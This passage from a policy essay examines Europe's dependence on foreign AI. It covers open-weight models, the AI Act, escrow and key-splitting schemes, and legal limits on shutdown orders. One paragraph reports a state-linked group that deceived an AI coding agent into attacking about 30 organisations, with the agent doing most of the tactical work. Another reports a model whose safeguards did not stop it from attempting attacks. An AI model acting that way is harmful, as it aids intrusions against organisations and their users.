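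Other critics doubt that the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would change much. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that it treats dependence as an information security problem and will probably preserve the status quo. CISPE, a group of European cloud providers, worries that American companies could carry on much as before, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, instead call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

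If most ministries choose a low assurance level, they can keep their American providers and still follow the law. In November, members of the European Parliament backed the aim of reducing foreign dependence, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported, but Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. OpenUK (2026) expects the negotiations to last well into 2027. It also thinks a preference for open source will gain real force only through a separate revision of the EU's procurement rules, which the Commission had postponed from July to September.

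### The AI Act's lighter duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. A developer must normally keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and details of the architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

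The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations poses such a risk. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must test for and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the models against theft, though the last requirement makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

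The amount of computation used in training is roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is probably above it. Moonshot also requires a separate agreement for large hosts, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such conditions as incompatible with the open-source exemption. The strongest open-weight models will therefore tend to face the full duties, while smaller European ones can benefit from the lighter rules.

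The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A withdrawal order works on a hosted service, and could make European hosts stop offering an open model, but the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Critics of open weights make this point, and here it limits the enforcement of a law passed by a legislature that most Europeans would consider legitimate. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to examine powerful models before their developers publish them.

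The duties fall on the developer, not on a hospital that uses the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. A hospital that fine-tunes K3 on its discharge letters would use far less computing than that.

### European models and the weights they are built on

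Mistral, based in Paris, is the closest Europe has to a leading AI laboratory. It publishes some models and keeps others closed. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. The licence allows anyone to use, change and sell the model. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, it fits on one server with eight H200 chips, half the hardware K3 needs.

European buyers give up some quality by choosing Mistral. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, which the Brussels research organisation Centre for Future Generations submitted to the Commission, puts Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones on standard benchmarks and finds that they cost more per token. The lag matters little for translating a letter but a lot for defending a network against new attacks.

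Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They published its training data and code as well as its weights, so other researchers can check how they made it or try to rebuild it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It is far smaller than K3, and its developers compared it with Meta's models from 2024. Switzerland is not in the EU, but an Italian ministry can use Apertus as freely as a Swiss one.

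The EU also funds OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that is developing open models covering all the EU's official languages. It started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Spain's ALIA and Italy's Minerva are national projects that have trained models from scratch.

Other governments start from someone else's weights, which is much cheaper. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analyses 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Forty of them disclose how they built their models, and 23 of those used an existing open-weight model at least partly. Some used more than one, which makes 36 uses in total:

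- Meta's Llama accounts for 14
- Mistral's models for 7
- Google's Gemma for 6
- Alibaba's Qwen for 5
- OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, for 3

Greece built its Krikri model on Llama. Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT and a Danish project used Mistral's models at least in part. PLLuM, announced in February 2025, was the last new project that year to use them. European governments increasingly trained models from scratch, while one new project each quarter used Qwen, in Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Uganda.

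Because Llama's weights are open, neither Meta nor Washington can take away Krikri, the Greek national model built on it. But Krikri's developers will eventually need a newer base model, and Meta has said that its Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Chavez thinks the supply of open models for such projects may be tightening, which would make training from scratch more attractive despite its cost.

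*Beyond Open Source*, by Open Future, a European research group that promotes digital commons, argues that European developers also need better shared data and clear legal permission to train on copyrighted material. Otherwise, Europe could publish capable models that still depend on data it does not control.

### Whether open weights are the quickest route

Supporters of open weights are right that no other measure in the European debate works as fast against a cut-off from foreign AI. A hospital with enough hardware can download K3 in less than two days and run it without any foreign provider. The Commission, by contrast, hopes to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and expects its planned factory for advanced chips to begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

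The Centre for Future Generations notes that providers of closed models also sell the infrastructure, safety tools and legal compliance that go with them. European organisations running an open-weight model would have to assemble these themselves, which takes time, and the Centre counts fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy for an advanced AI engineer. Most hospitals will therefore need a European company to run the model for them. Open weights make that easier because several European companies can host the same model, and a hospital can switch between them.

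The package gives open source a very small share of the planned investment. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), €120 billion would go to semiconductors, €200 billion to data centres, and €100 billion to gigafactories and other AI and cloud projects. Open source would get €2 billion over seven years, less than half of one per cent of the total. These figures are mostly targets for public and private money combined, so the actual investment could be much smaller.

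Public purchasing could matter more than grants. The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary American ones. If buyers moved 1 per cent of that to European open-source suppliers, those suppliers would earn an extra €2.64 billion a year, more than the Commission hopes to raise for open source over seven years. Governments control only part of this spending, but hospitals, schools and ministries are large customers with long contracts, and a company like Mistral needs such customers to pay for its next model.

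### Whether Chinese weights create a new dependency

The Centre for Future Generations objects that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Most of the best open models are Chinese, so if every European hospital were required to use the strongest open model, most would in practice have to use a Chinese one.

Beijing could refuse export licences for successors to Moonshot's K3, and Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant some political subjects. Moonshot's licence also gives it some influence over large European hosts, whereas Mistral's licence for Large 3 gives Mistral no such influence.

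But "simply" goes too far, because a halt to Chinese releases would affect Europeans only gradually, unlike the June shutdown. Europeans can also use models from several countries, such as a Chinese one for programming, a French one for public documents and a Swiss one for research. A government that relies only on American hosted models has no comparable fallback if Washington restricts them all.

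The Centre's own proposal takes account of much of this. The Centre wants public buyers to favour several European open-weight developers instead of betting on one, and it opposes forcing buyers to choose an open model where a closed one is clearly better. This approach is sound for a hospital's discharge letters, which do not need the strongest model. A cybersecurity agency would still have to choose between a stronger tool that Washington can withdraw and a weaker one that it cannot.

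### Whether chips and clouds matter more

Europe depends on foreign companies for the other layers of AI technology as well as for models. The EU produces about 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors and relies on the United States and East Asia for AI chips. The Centre for Future Generations puts the EU's share of global AI computing at 5 to 6 per cent, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the United States.

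American officials have already shown that they might limit chip supplies even to members of the EU and NATO. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, but only ten of them were EU countries. The other 17 member states, including Poland, Austria and Greece, would have faced limits, though companies never had to comply with the rule.

The shortage affects training more than use. Each planned gigafactory would have computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced chips. If these were H200s, they could hold about 4,700 copies of K3, enough to serve many public offices. They could also perform 10^26 operations in 16 days at full speed, or in about seven weeks at a third of full speed, a more realistic rate for training. One gigafactory could therefore train a very large model, but it would probably use American-designed chips.

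Relying on foreign chips and relying on foreign clouds create different risks. A foreign government that blocks chip exports cannot easily stop the chips already in Europe, so the damage builds up over years. If its government orders it to, an American cloud company can cut off a European customer immediately, including its access to any open model it runs there. For anyone who fears a sudden shutdown, moving the model to a European host is therefore more urgent than making chips in Europe. Chips and electricity are the bigger obstacles for a government that wants European companies to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

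### Whether Europe should promote models it cannot recall

Some supporters of European independence also have safety concerns about open models. The Centre for Future Generations warns that one serious incident of misuse could turn the public against them. It compares this with nuclear power, where accidents changed public opinion and regulation for decades. It therefore proposes requiring developers to give stronger evidence of safety before publishing more capable models.

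This argument is weak against a hospital using weights that are already public. Attackers can download the same weights themselves, so the hospital's copy adds almost no risk. The argument is also weak against publishing a Mistral model that trails the best open models by many months.

The case for state control becomes much stronger if Europe's investment succeeds. The Commission wants European companies to develop the most advanced AI. If a European laboratory overtook the Chinese open models and released its weights, anyone could download a more capable model than before. Public money would then have paid for a release that no European government could reverse. The Commission's promise of "appropriate safeguards" does not specify how it would decide whether to fund such a release. It would be wiser to settle the conditions before a developer has a finished model and a contract.

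### Which foreign acts an open model would defeat

The table covers a European hospital that has already downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers or with a European host outside the foreign state's reach.

| Act by a foreign state | Case | Would the open model defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a provider to cut off a hosted model | Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes, though the replacement may be weaker |
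| Demanding prompts from an American provider | The CLOUD Act | Yes for the prompts, but not for other records in an American cloud |
| Sanctioning an official or institution | The International Criminal Court, 2025 | Only for AI. Email and other services could still stop |
| Restricting chip exports | The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No, but installed chips would keep working |
| Preventing publication of newer weights | China's draft export catalogue, 2026 | No |
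| Shaping a model before release | Censorship in Chinese models | Only if someone finds the bias and retrains the model |

An open model is therefore most useful against the kind of act that surprised Europe in June. The European host in the table still needs chips, and in an emergency thousands of organisations would look for them at the same time. A ministry that waits for the next shutdown before renting hardware may find none available, even if it saved the weights years earlier.

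Keeping a fallback costs much less than replacing American models altogether. A ministry could use Claude or ChatGPT for daily work and keep Mistral Large 3 running on one rented eight-chip server, which would cost about $240,000 a year at the H200 price used earlier. Staff would have to use the fallback for some real work every month to find its weaknesses before they had to rely on it.

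## Ways to limit one government's power without full publication

A European ministry that keeps Mistral Large 3 as a fallback relies on weights that criminals can also download. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed arrangements that would protect such a customer from a foreign government while still letting someone deny criminals access to the model.

One example can test all of these approaches. A French hospital uses a hosted American model to write discharge letters and find weaknesses in its network. On a Friday evening, Washington orders the developer to cut off all foreign customers. A criminal wants the same model without its safeguards, to break into hospitals and extort money. This example only works if the model is better at hacking than any open one. Otherwise the criminal could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and restrictions on the American model would hardly affect him.

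### Tiered access

A developer that uses tiered access gives different groups different versions of a model. Anthropic did this by releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access.

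Tiered access does little for the hospital, because its prompts still go to the developer's servers. Anthropic's vetted partners lost Mythos 5 the same evening that everyone else lost Fable 5. By 30 June, only approved US government organisations and partners in Project Glasswing had regained access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The June executive order also lets the US government see the most capable models before any "trusted partner", under a classified threshold, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A French hospital would probably be among the last to get access.

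To misuse a model that runs on the developer's servers, a criminal has to deceive the developer or use someone else's account, and this can work for a while. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations with Anthropic's coding agent, after persuading the model that the group was testing defences. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Anthropic detected the campaign because the model ran on its servers.

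Giving weights to a select group is riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

### Staged and delayed release

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model in a limited form and publishes the weights later. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. In the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the deadline for publishing its weights, British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, the testers had no power to stop the release.

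A longer delay before publication could give defenders time to prepare. To reduce the risk of hacking, the developer could let software companies use the model to find flaws, wait until most users had installed the fixes, and then publish. Hospitals are slow to update equipment such as scanners, so this could take many months. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Özcan and colleagues want more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help, but no developer could put it in place alone.

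A simpler rule would be to publish a model's weights once an equally capable open model exists, because publishing then adds almost no risk. Under this rule, Anthropic could have published Mythos 5 after about five months, when Moonshot released the weights of the comparable K3.1 Pro. But the rule depends on another developer publishing first, so if every developer followed it, nobody would publish a model more capable than the existing open ones.

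If the developer of the hospital's model launches a new model every three months and publishes each one five months after launch, the newest published model will be between five and eight months old when the order comes. The hospital could switch to that model if it had hardware or a European host ready. The US government could still forbid the developer to publish anything further, and a longer delay between launch and publication would give officials more time to do so.

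Criminals get access to a model's weights on publication day, at the same time as everyone else. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, about a year after launching the model, but no developer appears to have tied a publication date to a measure of how well defences had caught up.

### Closed weights on the customer's own servers

A developer can also install a closed model in the customer's building, under a contract that forbids copying. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025, including at sites with no internet connection. A hospital's notes, for example, would stay on its own machines. By contrast, Anthropic said in its statement on the June order that it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks.

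The developer can encrypt the weights so that only a protected part of the chip can read them, a technique called confidential computing. It then sends the customer, such as a hospital, a key that unlocks the model. The terms of the key determine who has power over the hospital. A key that never expires protects the hospital from the US government, but it also prevents the developer from stopping a customer who turns out to be a criminal. If the key must be renewed every day, the hospital is almost as exposed to the US government as before.

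As a compromise, the developer could issue a key that lasts 90 days and replace it every 30, so the hospital would always have 60 to 90 days left on its key. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the June order, so the hospital would not have noticed the interruption. In a longer ban, it would have at least two months to move to another model. Shutting out an abusive customer would also take two to three months, so the developer should offer these terms only to organisations it has checked.

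According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, American law applies more easily to an installed copy than to a chat, because access to the weights is probably a release of technology. BIS could therefore block new installations or require a licence for each update. Lutnick's order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an order on the same terms could stop the developer from moving the model from one French hospital to another.

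The criminal would have to steal a copy, and each new site gives him another target. If each site has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, and thefts are independent, then for *n* sites:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each site holding the weights had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent for ten sites and 63 per cent for a hundred. A single thief could publish the weights. Encryption would lower the risk at each site, but a developer still could not safely install its best hacking model in every hospital.

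Local installation also strengthens governments that want a model for themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed that the US government run frontier AI on its own infrastructure. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon does not arise when the government controls the weights. Any government with an unsealed copy could train away the model's refusals.

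### Copies in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long used escrow to get a program's source code if its maker goes bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly deposit its weights in several countries and let a European host run them if the US government ordered a cut-off.

The closest working precedent is Microsoft's set of European commitments from April 2025. The company promised to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if a court required Microsoft to suspend services. It also promised to fight any government's suspension order in court, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. Kelly's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments* reports that Microsoft published a review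 of its own progress a year later. The Swiss copies do not appear to have been tested in an emergency.

Microsoft's wording might not have protected the hospital, because it mentions only courts and Lutnick's letter came from a government department. An escrow contract for weights would have to name administrative orders too. The US government could also treat a transfer of the weights from Switzerland to France as a re-export. A Swiss escrow company with American customers might comply with US restrictions even if Swiss law did not require it to.

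Splitting the decryption key makes pressure on any one holder less effective. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* learn nothing. Any *k* holders can then unlock the weights, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block access by withholding their parts. Suppose holders in France, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and the United States each have one part and any three can rebuild the key. The United States cannot block the hospital alone, because the other four holders can still rebuild the key, and France cannot unlock the model alone.

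If two parts were enough to release the weights, it would take four holders to block a release, which protects the hospital better. But two careless or dishonest holders could then give the weights to a criminal. The holders also need the developer's classifiers and monitoring tools. Without them, the French host would be running the model with only its refusal training as a safeguard. The developer would have to deposit every new version, and the host would need enough chips ready to run the model.

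### Shared control by several states

Several states could own or govern a model together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train the most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a looser scheme in which Western governments, perhaps starting with the G7, would agree on common standards in return for shared access to the technology.

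Shared access would not help the hospital if the only copy of the model were on American servers. Even Britain could not get an exemption in June. To protect the hospital, at least one other member would need a copy, the computers to run it, and the right to keep running it over American objections. Washington has little reason to agree to that while its companies lead.

Satellite navigation is a useful comparison for AI. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its governments were American allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that allies never find assurances of access fully credible. Galileo also shows that a group of states can run critical technology together, although a navigation system, unlike AI, does not need a much more capable successor every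 few months.

A group without the United States would face other problems. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo on a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, discusses a "third stack" that middle-sized powers would build from open models and varied hardware. These countries would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing, and Washington might try to break up the group by offering some of them separate deals.

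If several governments shared control of a model, criminals would be limited to hosted versions with safeguards, but they would look for the government with the weakest checks. The governments could also agree to cut off the same person or country, so shared control protects users from a single government but not from the whole group.

### Legal limits on shutdown orders

These arrangements all try to work around a government's power. Lawyers and companies have also proposed limits on the power itself, because existing limits are weak in the United States. The U.S. Code exempts BIS's export decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. A company can appeal, but under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* the appeal goes to the bureau's own head, who would have been judging an order signed by his superior, Lutnick. His decision is final, he has no fixed deadline, and the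 order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Its June statement asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay two days before the order. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government intends to switch models on and off.

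Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out options for limiting an agency's power over AI developers. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing safety report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would have to sue instead of issuing orders itself. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get fast court review.

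The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends a different set of limits:

- The government would publish the criteria for restricting a model, the notice period and the route for appeals.
- CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only on a written CAISI finding.
- Officials would have to find broad, ongoing harm before an emergency shutdown and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours.
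- Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which ended after 19 days. Requiring a written finding might have prevented it, since CAISI's researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's proposal would probably have protected the hospital better, because Amazon's jailbreak report does not fit any of the violations the proposal lists. The proposal's weakness is that an agency with secret evidence that foreign spies were using a model could not act on its own judgement. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in such a rule.

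The criminal gains little from these limits, since the developer keeps its safeguards and can still ban him. But if he found a serious jailbreak and the developer refused to act, a court case would give him more time to use it.

Congress appears to have passed none of this by early December. Even a statute might leave gaps, because the president could use sanctions law or another emergency power. Promises within the executive branch are even weaker. Ten days after the June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce imposed what R Street, a Washington think tank, calls a mandatory preclearance regime.

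### The hospital and the criminal compared

| Arrangement | The hospital after the order | Who can still be coerced | The criminal | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Loses the model that evening | The developer | Must deceive the developer or use another account | Yes, Anthropic |
| Publication after five months | Falls back on a model five to eight months old | The developer, before publication | Gets the full weights five months after launch | Delayed release yes, but not tied to defences |
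| Local installation, 90-day key | Keeps the model for 60 to 90 days | The developer, when the key needs renewing | Must steal a copy | Installation yes, but no known case with these terms |
| Escrow, three of five holders | Regains the model once three holders agree and a host is ready | Three holders together | Must get the weights and three parts of the key | Only for ordinary software |
| Shared control | Keeps access if another member has a copy and can run it | The members acting together | Looks for the member with the weakest checks | For satellites, but not for leading AI models |
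| Legal limits | May avoid the cut-off or face a shorter one | The developer, under a lawful order | Faces the same safeguards as now | Not in the United States |
| Full publication | Keeps its own copy | Outside hosts, but not holders of private copies | Downloads the model and removes its safeguards | Yes, many developers |

Some of these measures would work better together. A 90-day key would keep the hospital running while the escrow holders decided whether to release the weights. A law requiring officials to give reasons would help the holders judge whether an order responded to a real danger. The combination would be expensive, so hospitals would probably have to share an installation.

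### Trust and irreversibility

Supporters of open weights can object that every arrangement except publication depends on trusting whoever holds the weights. The hospital would have to trust that the developer will renew its key, that escrow holders will resist American pressure, or that a future Congress will not change a law. The Stanford memo reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that "without trust, assurances are secondary to mutual leverage". A promise to sue also offers limited protection, because a company may have to obey an order while it fights it in court.

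The objection is strong, but some arrangements require less trust than others. A hospital that needs three of five independent countries to keep a promise is safer than one that relies on a single company in San Francisco.

Critics of publication reply that an arrangement that fails the hospital can be improved afterwards. If 90 days proves too short, the developer can offer 180. Published weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, so no one can take back a model that proves able to help an amateur make a pathogen. Supporters of publication can answer that secrecy also does permanent harm, for example to a dissident who goes to prison because a provider handed over her prompts. A theft from an escrow vault would be as irreversible as publication, although it might come years later, when defenders were better prepared.

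Critics of open release have the better argument when a model has dangerous abilities that no open model yet has, because a mistaken release could hurt people everywhere. But keeping the weights closed does little to stop criminals if the model only matches what anyone can already download, and it harms legitimate users such as hospitals.

The closed arrangements would give the dissident almost nothing. No developer will install its best model on her laptop under contract, and escrow holders and allied governments would release a model only to approved hosts. Better legal limits on shutdown orders might keep her hosted account open, but the provider could still read what she types. To use a model privately, she would still need one with published weights.
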